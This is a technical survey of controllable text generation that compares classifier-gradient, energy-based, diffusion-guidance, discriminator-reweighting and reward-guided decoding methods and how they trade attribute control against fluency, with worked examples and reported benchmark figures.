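# Decoding-Time and Prompt-Based Control of Language Models: Attribute Control Against Text Fluency

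## What controlling a language model means, and how control and fluency are measured

Controllable text generation means making a language model write text with a chosen property, or attribute, such as positive sentiment, a topic like science, or the absence of toxicity. The model being controlled, called the base model, has usually been trained on a very large body of text, and its weights usually stay fixed. There are two main families of methods. Decoding-time control changes the model's internal activations or its next-word probabilities while it writes. Prompt-based control adds a label, a set of trained vectors, or a written instruction to the model's input, then lets the model write as it normally would.

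The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into two demands. The text has to meet a given condition, and it has to stay fluent, helpful and varied. In the survey's example of meeting only the first demand, someone who wants advice on growing tomatoes gets the reply "Tomatoes need sun water good grow", which is on topic but ungrammatical. The two demands tend to conflict. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) cites work going back to 2017 in which stronger control over sentiment, keywords or style made text less natural, with repetition or a drift in meaning.

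### How a model writes the next word

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The model then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

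Suppose the text so far is "The potato" and the vocabulary has only four tokens, "is", "salad", "chip" and "of", with logits 3, 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 31.2, so the probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and most of them are bad continuations. Each is improbable, but together they are probable enough that sampling from the full distribution picks one fairly often. Top-k sampling draws only from the *k* most likely tokens. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used it with k = 10, on the grounds that a very unlikely word harms the text after it, since the model wasn't trained on such mistakes. With k = 2 in the example, the probability of "is" rises to 0.73 and that of "salad" to 0.27, while "chip" and "of" are excluded.

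The best *k* varies by position, because hundreds of words might fit in one place and only one in another. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold *p*. Another common setting, temperature, divides the logits before the softmax. Values below 1 give the likely tokens even more probability.

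### One identity, two routes

Write *x* for a text and *a* for the attribute. The base model supplies p(x), the probability of the text. Controlled generation means drawing from p(x|a), the probability of the text given that it has the attribute. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(x|a) = p(x) · p(a|x) / p(a)

Here p(a|x) is the probability that a given text has the attribute, which a classifier estimates. The denominator is the same for every text, so it only rescales the result, and the rule shortens to p(x|a) ∝ p(x) p(a|x), where ∝ means "is proportional to". A good controlled text has a high probability under the base model and a high classifier score for the attribute.

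The table shows three continuations of "The potato" with invented probabilities, and assumes that no others are possible. The last two columns give the probability of each continuation after control. At strength 1, this is the product of the first two columns, rescaled to sum to 1. At strength 3, the classifier's number is cubed before the multiplication.

| Continuation | Base model | Chance it is positive | Strength 1 | Strength 3 |
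|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is a root vegetable" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| "is a pretty bad idea" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| "is delicious" | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.93 |

Strength 0 gives back the base model. Strength 1 is exactly Bayes' rule, and the neutral sentence is still the most likely one because the base model gives it such a high probability. Raising the strength makes positive text more reliable. But at strength 3, samples come from a distribution more strongly positive than p(x|a), and the base model's probabilities, which favor natural-sounding text, have less influence.

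The usual measure of how far control has moved the model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over texts drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of a text's new probability to its old one. It is zero when nothing has changed. In the example, it is 0.32 at strength 1 and 1.90 at strength 3.

No one can list every possible text and reweight the list to draw from p(x|a). The identity suggests a practical alternative, which is to keep p(x) as it is and bring in p(a|x) token by token during generation. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) did this with a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and a sentiment classifier with about a thousand parameters per attribute. Without the classifier, the model continued "The potato" with a remark about cauliflower being in season. When the classifier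 pushed it towards positive sentiment, it produced "The potato chip recipe you asked for! We love making these". A new attribute needs only a new classifier, which takes little compute to train. However, the classifier has to score unfinished text, and "The potato" on its own contains almost no evidence of sentiment.

The other route is to learn p(x|a) directly and choose *a* through the input. Generation works as before, except that every next-token probability also depends on *a*. An early example is CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters whose training texts carried labels called control codes. To get a positive continuation, a user places a code for reviews and a rating of 5.0 before "The potato". Dathathri and colleagues attribute CTRL's quality to training that directly maximises p(x|a), but its developers had to choose the codes before training a very large model. Two later techniques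 also take this route. One trains a short set of input vectors while the base model stays frozen. In the other, the user asks in words for an upbeat sentence about a potato and relies on the model having learned to follow instructions.

### Measuring control and fluency

Attribute accuracy is the share of generated texts that a classifier or human judge labels as having the attribute. The classifier should not be the one used for steering. Even among separate classifiers, the score depends on which one is used. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, averaged the scores from three sentiment classifiers because texts from a single system could score 97.6% on one and 81% on another.

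A score also needs a baseline. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which presents a decoding-time method, picked 5,000 neutral prompts that GPT-2 was about equally likely to continue with positive or negative sentiment. The uncontrolled model's continuations were 50.02% positive, so an accuracy near 50% on such prompts means no control.

The standard automatic measure of fluency is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token under some scoring model. If the scoring model gives the four words of the continuation "is delicious and healthy" probabilities of 0.2, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.04, their negative natural logarithms are 1.61, 3.00, 1.39 and 3.22. These average 2.30, and *e* to the power 2.30 is 10. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words. Replacing "healthy" with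 a word that makes no sense there, at a probability of 0.0001, raises the perplexity to about 45, because a single token has a large effect on the average in a short text.

Lower perplexity usually counts as more fluent, but very low perplexity can indicate repetitive text. Holtzman and colleagues found that human-written text had a perplexity of 12.38 under GPT-2 Large, while text generated by always taking the most likely token had a perplexity of 1.50, and 73.66% of those passages ended in a repeating loop. The sampling rule also affects perplexity, even without any attempt at control. Text from the same model had a perplexity of 22.73 with unrestricted sampling and 6.88 with top-k sampling at k = 40. Perplexities are therefore comparable only when the scoring model and the sampling rule are the same, which is rarely true across papers. For example, Dathathri and colleagues scored with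 the original GPT and sampled with k = 10, while Liu, Sap and colleagues scored with GPT-2 XL and used nucleus sampling.

Because loops get such good perplexities, most studies also report a measure of repetition. One such measure, distinct-n, is the number of different n-grams (runs of *n* words) divided by the total number of n-grams. "The potato is good and the potato is cheap" has nine words, six of them different, so distinct-1 is 6/9, or 0.67. It has eight two-word runs, six of them different, so distinct-2 is 6/8, or 0.75.

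A distinct-1 score depends heavily on which texts are counted together. Dathathri and colleagues counted across all the samples for a task, while Liu, Sap and colleagues counted across the 25 continuations of each prompt. Uncontrolled GPT-2 scored 0.37 in Dathathri and colleagues' sentiment tests and 0.58 in Liu, Sap and colleagues' tests. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) showed that the measure also penalises longer texts.

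Researchers check these measures against human ratings. Dathathri and colleagues had three people rate each text's fluency from 1 to 5 and averaged the scores. Much recent work uses another language model as the rater instead. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering models towards arbitrary concepts, the judge model gives each reply three separate scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency.

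### Why a curve and not a point

Nearly every decoding-time method has a control strength, a number that sets how strongly it steers the model. Each setting gives one score for control and one for fluency, so testing many settings traces a curve of one against the other. Liu, Sap and colleagues varied the strength from −3.4 (strongly negative) to 3.4 (strongly positive) on 1,000 neutral prompts and found a smooth trade-off. They reported their main results at 3.2, because around there further losses of fluency began to bring smaller gains in sentiment. That choice is sensible, but a user who wanted a merely friendly chatbot would pick a different strength.

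In the *DExperts* paper's own comparison, the method produced 94.46% positive text when steering neutral prompts towards positive sentiment, and its overall perplexity for positive steering was 45.83. GeDi, another decoding-time method, scored 86.01% and 58.41. *DExperts* is better on both measures at these settings, so it Pareto-dominates GeDi there. A third system, GPT-2 trained further on positive web text, scored 77.24% and 30.52. It has less control but better fluency than *DExperts*, so these numbers do not rank the two. Comparing their fluency at equal control would require the perplexity of *DExperts* with its strength reduced until its text was also 77% positive.

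*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends comparing whole Pareto fronts, meaning the settings that no other setting dominates, to address the suspicion that someone picked a flattering operating point. That suspicion is fair in this field, since control can look excellent at a setting where the text is no longer fluent. In the experiments of *Air-Decoding* (2023), accuracy stayed high at large control strengths while fluency kept getting worse, unless the method's own correction was switched on. This pattern is called attribute collapse.

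Recent studies of activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal activations, mostly report curves of control against fluency, or fix either control or fluency and compare methods on the other. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports better fluency at the same steering effect, in tests that include positive sentiment. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the strongest control over emotions and personality traits that each method reaches while fluency and adherence to the prompt both stay above 85 out of 100. It repeats the comparison at other thresholds in case 85 favors a particular method.

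A written prompt has no strength setting, so it gives a single point rather than the curve a steering method gives as its strength varies. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) plots both on AxBench, with the concept score on one axis and a combined score for fluency and instruction-following on the other. The adjustable methods were run at twelve strengths. One method used a steering vector computed from the difference between average activations with and without the concept. It came close to the concept scores of the paper's own model only at strengths where the quality of its text had collapsed. A table of concept scores alone would have hidden that collapse and made the two look close in performance.

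Some comparisons measure each system at only one point on the trade-off between control and fluency. Lorandi and Belz ran each of their twelve systems at its developers' default settings. This is fair and reflects how most people would use the software, but a system can rank low on control because its developers preferred fluency, or low on fluency because they preferred control.

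## Steering hidden states with classifier gradients

The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM) of Dathathri and colleagues steers a language model with the gradient of a classifier's score. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to one set of numbers raises another number fastest. Training uses gradients to change a model's weights, but PPLM keeps the weights fixed and changes the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes from a particular text. It computes a new change for each token.

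### One token in PPLM

GPT-2 is a transformer, a network whose layers let each position in a text draw on earlier ones. For every token processed, each layer computes a key, which determines how strongly later positions attend to that token, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. The model stores these vectors in a cache, H, to avoid reprocessing the whole text at each step. Apart from the latest token, earlier text affects the next prediction only through this cache, so PPLM changes only the cache.

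Suppose the text so far is "The potato" and the attribute is science. PPLM produces the next token as follows:

1. In a forward pass, the model reads the latest token and the cache and computes next-token probabilities.
2. An attribute model turns the result into a score, log p(a|x).
3. A backward pass computes how a small change to each cached key and value would change that score.
4. PPLM shifts the keys and values a short way in the direction that raises the score. It repeats steps 1 to 4 between 3 and 10 times.
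5. A final forward pass with the shifted cache gives new probabilities.
6. PPLM samples a token from them, adds it to the text and starts again.

The attribute model in step 2 can be simple. For topics it is a list of words, and the score is the logarithm of their total probability as the next token. For example, raising the total probability of the words on the science list from 0.02 to 0.10 raises the score from −3.9 to −2.3. Raising the score also makes related words that aren't on the list more likely. For sentiment, the attribute model is a one-layer classifier that takes as input the average of the model's output vectors, including the one that would follow the next token. The next token hasn't been chosen yet, and a random draw has no gradient, so PPLM feeds in a blend of all the candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

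The update in step 4 is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

Here ΔH is the total shift, which starts at zero, and g is the gradient of the score with respect to ΔH. The step size α is the control strength. Dividing by a power of the gradient's length ‖g‖ keeps the steps a manageable size, and with γ = 1 every step has length α. The sentiment experiments used ten repeats with α = 0.03, and the topic experiments used three with α = 0.01.

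PPLM makes two further adjustments for topic control, because a science text needs a science word somewhere but not at every position. It divides the gradient by the largest gradient length so far, which makes the steps smaller where a topic word is unlikely to fit. It also shifts only the keys and values of the last five tokens.

### Three protections for fluency

Nothing in g favors grammatical text. Dathathri and colleagues warned that unchecked updates would "quickly result in unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples". The comparison is with image classifiers, which can label an image as an object with almost complete confidence when it looks like noise to a person. A classifier learns from real examples, so its scores mean little far away from them, and following its gradient for long enough leads there.

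PPLM's first protection for fluency is a KL term with a weight of 0.01, which makes each update also reduce the divergence between the modified and unmodified next-token distributions.

The second, geometric-mean fusion, acts during sampling. PPLM draws the token from a distribution proportional to p̃^0.9 · p^0.1, where p̃ is the modified probability and p the original one. (The exponent on p̃ varies between 0.8 and 0.95.) Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, "is" and "experiment", with original probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and the updates bring both to 0.5. Fusion lowers "experiment" to 0.33, or to 0.20 with exponents of 0.8 and 0.2. The original model therefore still affects the probability of every token, but strong enough updates can outweigh it.

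As a third protection, PPLM generates ten samples, discards any whose average distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3 score is too low, and ranks the rest by attribute score.

These measures work only up to a point. One test raised α for the prompt "The potato" and the topic of science, keeping everything else the same. At 0.04 the text was still grammatical, although it explained that potatoes have a structure called electron spin resonance. At 0.05 it repeated "experiment", a word on the science list, over and over. Stopping the updates after the first 20 tokens made such loops much rarer. Unlikely pairings of prompt and topic needed two or three times the usual step size. The paper presents the results as fluent and sensible, but its continuation of "The pizza" for the topic of space includes "space for an outdoor space space, according to space listings", which raises the score simply by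 repeating "space".

### What the ablation tested

To find out which parts of PPLM matter, Dathathri and colleagues compared four variants. B is plain GPT-2. BR adds filtering and ranking of ten samples, while BC adds the gradient updates and takes a single sample. BCR combines the gradient updates with the filtering and ranking. Each variant generated 420 texts for topic control, from 20 prompts and seven word lists, and 90 for sentiment control, from 15 prompts. Human raters compared texts from two variants at a time and chose which showed the attribute, with "both" and "neither" as options. They also rated each text's fluency.

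| Variant | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Perplexity (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) | Perplexity (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 11.1% | 3.60 | 39.9 | 19.3% | 3.54 | 42.1 |
| BR | 15.8% | 3.68 | 38.4 | 41.5% | 3.65 | 44.6 |
| BC | 46.9% | 3.39 | 43.6 | 39.6% | 2.79 | 41.8 |
| BCR | 51.7% | 3.52 | 44.0 | 73.7% | 3.29 | 46.6 |

For topics, nearly all the control came from the gradients, which lowered fluency by about 0.2 points. For sentiment, ranking ten ordinary GPT-2 samples gave slightly more control than the gradients did, with no loss of fluency. According to the paper, this is because plain GPT-2 produces negative text fairly often, so ten samples usually include some. The ranking was also stricter for sentiment, keeping only the best of ten samples, compared with the best three for topics. Combining the two techniques gave far more control over sentiment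 than either did alone.

The gradients lowered human fluency ratings of sentiment-controlled text by 0.75 points, a large drop on a five-point scale. Perplexity, however, improved slightly, from 42.1 to 41.8. I would trust the human ratings here, and they suggest that studies reporting only perplexity can understate the damage from gradient steering.

The comparison tested only some of PPLM's protections. No variant keeps the gradients while removing the KL term or the fusion, so the only support for those two is the argument about adversarial text. BCR adds the repetition filter and the ranking together, so either could explain why fluency recovered from 2.79 with BC to 3.29 with BCR.

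### Applying gradients to a whole text

PPLM writes from left to right and can't revise a token once it has sampled it. Energy-based methods instead start with a rough version of the whole continuation and adjust every position together, which lets the classifier score a complete text. They define an energy, for example

E(x) = −log p(x) − λ log p(a|x)

and aim to sample texts with probability proportional to exp(−E). That works out as p(x) · p(a|x)^λ, or Bayes' rule with a control strength of λ. The usual sampling procedure, Langevin dynamics, repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the energy and adds random noise, so that it yields varied samples and not just the single lowest-energy text.

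Tokens are discrete, so these methods have to work on continuous stand-ins for them. *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) uses a full set of logits at each position. Its energy function includes a fluency term that rewards logits matching the base model's predictions. The other constraints compete with fluency, so taking the top token at each position can still give disfluent text. COLD therefore chooses each token from the base model's *k* most likely tokens at that position.

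In *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022) instead adjusted embeddings, the much shorter vectors that represent tokens inside the model. After every step, their method, MuCoLa, moves each vector to the nearest token embedding. Without this, most of the low-energy solutions were garbled text, the failure Dathathri and colleagues had predicted for PPLM. MuCoLa also replaces the fixed weight λ with a threshold, such as a toxicity probability below 0.01. The classifier's influence grows while the text violates the threshold and fades once the text meets it, leaving only the base model's term. In their tests, a stricter threshold reduced toxicity while perplexity stayed about the same.

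There are two reasons to doubt that MuCoLa avoids the trade-off. First, *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) showed that neither COLD nor MuCoLa samples from its target distribution, in MuCoLa's case by working out the exact result for a toy model. Second, the perplexity results varied between papers. On toxicity avoidance, Kumar and colleagues measured 25.5 for plain GPT-2 and 29.9 for MuCoLa, while Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *BOLT*, measured 6.6 and 35.1 on a different set of prompts.

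BOLT returns to left-to-right generation. It adds an adjustable bias to the base model's logits at each position, generates a whole continuation, computes the energy, and uses its gradient to adjust the biases before generating again. Since every token still depends on the ones before it, the text stays more coherent. In sentiment control, human judges picked BOLT's text as the most fluent 74.4% of the time, against 10.0% for MuCoLa. One MuCoLa sample reads "The chicken, is a perfect, and very, very, very, very". However, 65.0% of MuCoLa's texts conveyed the right sentiment, against 56.7% of BOLT's. BOLT was also about 17 times as fast as MuCoLa.

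BOLT lost its advantage when the text had to include four or five given keywords. Its perplexity was 34.6, against 25.9 for MuCoLa and 18.6 for COLD. The BOLT paper attributes this to the extra rounds of optimisation needed to include every keyword, which disrupt the base model's original output. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) builds on BOLT and aims to reduce this loss of fluency by searching over actual tokens instead of continuous values.

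### Guidance in diffusion language models

A diffusion language model generates a whole text by gradually removing noise, so it already has the continuous draft that energy-based methods have to construct. Li, Thickstun and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation*, trained a small one with 80 million parameters. It starts from random vectors and turns them into word embeddings over many steps. At each step, three gradient updates raise

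λ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t) + log p(c | x_{t−1})

where x_t is the current noisy draft, x_{t−1} is the next, slightly cleaner one, and c is the desired property. The first term measures how plausible the new draft is to the diffusion model, and the second is a classifier's score. Here λ weights fluency, so raising it weakens control. Earlier guidance methods for image diffusion had no such term, but Li and colleagues found it instrumental for generating fluent text.

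Diffusion-LM did best on properties of a whole sentence. At matching a given grammatical structure, it scored 86.0, against 17.9 for FUDGE, which reweights next-token probabilities from left to right. One early mistake can make FUDGE miss the structure, whereas Diffusion-LM can adjust the words around it. But Diffusion-LM's text was noticeably less fluent when it had to match both a structure and a required piece of content than when it had to match only one. The underlying model was also worse at predicting text than an equivalent left-to-right model, and about seven times slower. *Don't Let It Fade* (2025) addresses another weakness of classifier guidance in diffusion models, which is that later denoising steps can undo the classifier's edits. The paper calls this update-forgetting.

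Larger diffusion models now often use classifier-free guidance, which needs no separate classifier. The model makes two predictions at each step, one with the instruction and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them:

guided logit = ℓ_without + (1 + γ)(ℓ_with − ℓ_without)

Here γ is the guidance scale. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two log-probabilities serves as a classifier's score for the instruction.

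A little guidance can make text more fluent. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) measured perplexity on seven tasks at guidance weights from 0 to 4, and it was lowest at 0.5 on all seven. For sentiment, it fell from 84 without guidance to 31 at 0.5. At a weight of 4, perplexity was 3.6 to 11.2 times its minimum, depending on the task.

The best scale may also change during generation. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* used reinforcement learning to train a small network to choose among 13 scales from 0 to 3 as LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, filled in a masked text. The reward came only at the end and combined control, fluency and, in the rewriting tasks, preservation of meaning. Averaging the network's choices gave one schedule per task. Compared with the best fixed scale, the share of shortened sentences with an acceptable length rose from 76.0% to 92.8%, and perplexity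 fell from 302 to 206. For turning negative reviews positive, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 40.2%, and perplexity fell from 137 to 110.

The learned schedules differ sensibly by task. For length and keywords, guidance peaks in the early to middle steps, when the sentence takes shape. For turning positive reviews negative, it starts at about 2.5 and declines, which fixes the sentiment early and leaves the wording less constrained later. These schedules improve on a fixed scale but don't remove the trade-off between control and fluency. A simple declining schedule gave a lower perplexity of 95 on the negative-to-positive task, but only 26.0% accuracy. The reward also included fluency measured by perplexity, the same measure the paper uses to judge the results. Given this overlap and the sentiment ablation above, I'd want human ratings as well.

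### Satisfying the classifier without controlling the text

In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) tested what happens when a method follows a classifier without any safeguards. They used concept-bottleneck models, in which an encoder compresses a text into a short code, classifiers predict the text's attributes from that code, and a generator writes from it. Generating new text with desired attributes requires finding a code for them. The obvious method is classifier inversion, which adjusts the code by gradient steps until the classifiers predict those attributes.

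The optimisation succeeded according to the classifiers used for steering, but it failed to control the attributes of the generated text. On restaurant reviews with four attributes, including sentiment and cuisine, separate classifiers found the requested values in 41% to 47% of cases across four base models, compared with about 42.5% by chance. Much of the text consisted of repetition loops or had nothing to do with restaurants, and a language-model judge rated none of 20 samples as a fluent review.

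The inverted codes lay three to seven times farther from the codes of real reviews than working codes did, so the generator received inputs unlike any in its training. Penalising that distance raised accuracy to 57.5% with GPT-2 and 52.9% with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and cut perplexity from about 130 to about 20. Accuracy was higher still, at 67.7% and 81.7% on the same test, when Bing and Shao trained a small network to predict the average code of real reviews with the requested attributes. This simpler method needed no gradient steps during generation.

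The experiment covers only this type of model, and PPLM has terms that keep it close to its base model. But in earlier benchmark results that Bing and Shao quote, PPLM scored 42.5% on a combination of the four attributes left out of training, which is also chance. Protecting fluency isn't enough to ensure that following a classifier's gradient produces the requested text.

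## Reweighting next-token probabilities with discriminators

PPLM runs the base model forwards and backwards several times for every token. Changing only the output probabilities, and not the activations, takes less computation. The base model gives each candidate token a probability, and a separate model, the discriminator, scores how well each candidate fits the attribute. The method multiplies the two numbers, rescales the results to sum to 1 and samples a token. It needs no gradients from the base model, so it can work through an API that returns only token probabilities. FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts all work this way but compute the score differently.

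### FUDGE: predicting how the text will end

Bayes' rule applies to each token as well as to a whole text:

probability of x_t after control ∝ p(x_t | x_{1:t−1}) · p(a | x_{1:t})

Here x_t is a candidate for the next token, x_{1:t−1} is the text so far and x_{1:t} is the same text with the candidate added. The base model supplies the first factor, and the second is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, given how it begins. If that probability were exact, this procedure would sample from p(x|a). The rescaling at each step divides by the previous step's classifier score, p(a | x_{1:t−1}), so over a whole text every score cancels except the last, which leaves p(x) · p(a|x) / p(a).

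In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained small classifiers to estimate the second factor. They gave every prefix of a training text the label of the full text. If "The film was slow at first, but I loved it" is labeled positive, so is "The film was slow". From many such prefixes, the classifier learns how often texts that begin a certain way turn out positive.

This training lets FUDGE account for words it hasn't generated yet. In one test, it had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear", and it wrote "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." "Clear" was already a reasonable next word after seven syllables, but "pretty" moved it to the tenth, where the rhyme belonged. A simpler baseline for topic control, which only raised the logits of topic words at every step, often repeated those words over and over.

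Separate classifiers can be combined by adding their log-probabilities. For the couplets, Yang and Klein did this with one classifier for metre, one for rhyme and one for ending the sentence. Adding the log-probabilities assumes that the three properties are independent given the text so far, which is only roughly true.

FUDGE's main computational burden is that the classifier has to score every candidate token separately. Yang and Klein kept this manageable by using small networks and considering only the base model's 200 most likely tokens. They noted that multiplying the classifier's logits by a constant would strengthen control, but did not do so because the result would no longer follow Bayes' rule.

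### GeDi: a small language model as the classifier

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found a way to score the whole vocabulary at once. They took a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 and trained it further on labelled texts, each with a control code in front. The result is a class-conditional language model, which can predict the next token of a positive text (code c) or a negative one (code c̄). One pass with each code gives two probabilities for every token, and Bayes' rule turns them into a class probability:

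p(c | x_{1:t}) = p(c) · p(x_{1:t} | c) / [p(c) · p(x_{1:t} | c) + p(c̄) · p(x_{1:t} | c̄)]

Suppose the two codes are equally likely and the text so far favors neither. If "delightful" has a probability of 0.004 with the positive code and 0.001 with the negative one, its probability of belonging to the positive class is 0.8. If "cinematic" has a probability of 0.01 with both, its probability of belonging to the positive class is 0.5. Training on movie reviews makes "cinematic" more likely, but the effect cancels in the comparison because it is the same for both codes.

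The cancellation worked fairly well in a test on the openings of book chapters. Human raters thought 55% to 65% of the text resembled movie reviews when the small models wrote it themselves, but only 2% to 16% did when the same models guided the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. The figure for GPT-2 XL alone was 3%.

GeDi departs from Bayes' rule in several ways. It divides the log-probability of the text by its length, which makes the scores more stable for texts of different lengths. It then samples from

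p_base(x_t | x_{1:t−1}) · p(c | x_{1:t})^ω

with ω = 30 in most experiments, where Bayes' rule would have ω = 1. It also removes tokens with low class probabilities, although it keeps any token above 0.8 and always leaves at least 20% of the reweighted probability.

Krause and colleagues also gave the small model a second training objective that rewards correct classification, because language models trained only to predict text tend to be weaker classifiers than models trained to classify. This made the small model a more accurate classifier but worse at predicting text.

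Unfinished text is hard to judge. When Krause and colleagues used GeDi to avoid toxicity, some samples stopped mid-sentence. They thought this was probably because no classifier can be sure a text is non-toxic until it ends, so the token that ends the text gets a high score. They fixed this by building in a prior assumption that the text is non-toxic. That raised every token's score, so they also had to raise the threshold from 0.8 to 0.97 to keep toxic tokens out.

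### DExperts: comparing two language models directly

DExperts has no classifier. Liu and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2 further on text with the attribute (the expert) and another on text with the opposite attribute (the anti-expert). At each step, the method adds the difference between their logits to the base model's logits:

p̃(x_t | x_{1:t−1}) = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, expert and anti-expert, and α is the control strength. Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so the formula is equivalent to

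p̃ ∝ p · (p⁺ / p⁻)^α

A token becomes more likely if the expert gives it a higher probability than the anti-expert does.

GeDi starts from a similar comparison but converts it into a class probability, which can't exceed 1. The formulas imply that once a text is clearly positive, most ordinary next tokens have class probabilities near 1, so GeDi barely favors one over another. The same is true of FUDGE. DExperts compares only the probabilities of the next token, so it can keep favoring positive tokens just as strongly after the text is already positive.

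The table shows how α changes the next-token probabilities in an invented example, where the text so far is "The painting" and the aim is positive sentiment. The last three columns give each token's probability after reweighting.

| Next token | Base model | Expert / anti-expert ratio | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "of" | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| "shows" | 0.30 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
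| "was" | 0.08 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| "good" | 0.02 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

At α = 2, the method generates "The painting good" about three times in four. The ratio for "good" can be 10 even when both models give the word a low probability, such as 0.001 from the expert and 0.0001 from the anti-expert. Dividing one probability by the other cancels what the two models have in common. This helps with a word like "cinematic", to which both give similar probabilities, but it does harm when both give a word a low probability because it is ungrammatical.

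DExperts therefore removes the base model's unlikely tokens before reweighting. It uses top-k or nucleus sampling to choose which tokens to keep and sets the logits of the rest to minus infinity, so the experts can't bring them back. In the example, keeping the top three tokens removes "good". At α = 2, the probabilities become 0.36 for "of", 0.50 for "shows" and 0.13 for "was". If the method samples "was", "good" is a natural next word and the experts can safely make it more likely. If the cut-off came after reweighting, "good" would remain as the most likely token.

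Liu and colleagues also tested a version with only an anti-expert, using the base model as the expert. This version needs no examples of the desired attribute and worked well for avoiding toxicity. It did poorly at steering negative prompts toward positive continuations, since moving away from negative text doesn't necessarily lead to positive text.

### What the three methods need

All three methods need the base model's next-token probabilities and a discriminator that divides text into the same tokens. They don't need the base model's weights or activations. Liu and colleagues applied DExperts to a version of GPT-3 whose API returned only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and the method still greatly reduced toxicity.

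| Method | Training data in the original tests | Extra models | Extra work per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 10 million GPT-2 samples for poetry and topics; labelled sentences for formality | One small classifier per attribute, or several for a complex one | Score up to 200 candidates |
| GeDi | Labelled movie reviews, online comments or news articles | One class-conditional language model | Two passes through the small model |
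| DExperts | About 9,600 movie reviews for sentiment; about 1.6 million comments for toxicity | An expert and an anti-expert | One pass through each |

These methods can work with little training data. After about three minutes of training on roughly 650 comments, DExperts reduced toxicity to about the same level as GeDi. The methods are also much faster than PPLM. In Krause and colleagues' tests with GPT-2 XL, generating a token took 0.060 seconds without control, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM.

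### From classifiers to reward models

A classifier's labels suit attributes such as formality, but other goals are matters of degree. People may also find it easier to choose the more helpful of two replies than to decide whether a single reply is helpful. Later methods therefore replace the classifier with a reward model, which gives a text a numerical score.

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, score each of the base model's top *k* tokens with a reward ρ between 0 and 1, then sample from

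softmax(z + βρ)

A reward model can steer decoding by multiplying each candidate token's probability by e^(βρ), where ρ is the token's reward and β is the control strength. The reward model reads from left to right and stores its earlier computations, so it only has to process one new token for each candidate.

The extra computation depends mostly on the size of the reward model relative to the base model. Deng and Raffel calculated that a reward model based on the smallest GPT-2 increases the computation needed for generation to 3.4 times the usual amount with GPT-2 Large, but adds only about 3% with the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. PPLM needs four times as much computation as ordinary generation with either base model, because most of its computation takes place inside the base model.

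Like FUDGE, reward-augmented decoding trains its scorer on unfinished texts. Some other methods use a reward model trained only on complete texts. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a model may give an unfinished text any score. For example, it could score every finished text correctly and every unfinished text 0, which would perfectly satisfy its training objective but give no guidance until the last token.

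Rashid and colleagues instead train on pairs of unfinished replies, treating the opening of the better reply as better than an equally long opening of the worse one. This gives sensible scores on average, although two replies may begin equally well and differ only later.

GenARM gets a score for every token from the design of its reward model. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, define a reply's reward as the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities under a second language model, p_r. They train p_r on pairs of replies so that the preferred one has the higher total, then sample from

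p_base(x_t | x_{1:t−1}) · p_r(x_t | x_{1:t−1})^(1/β)

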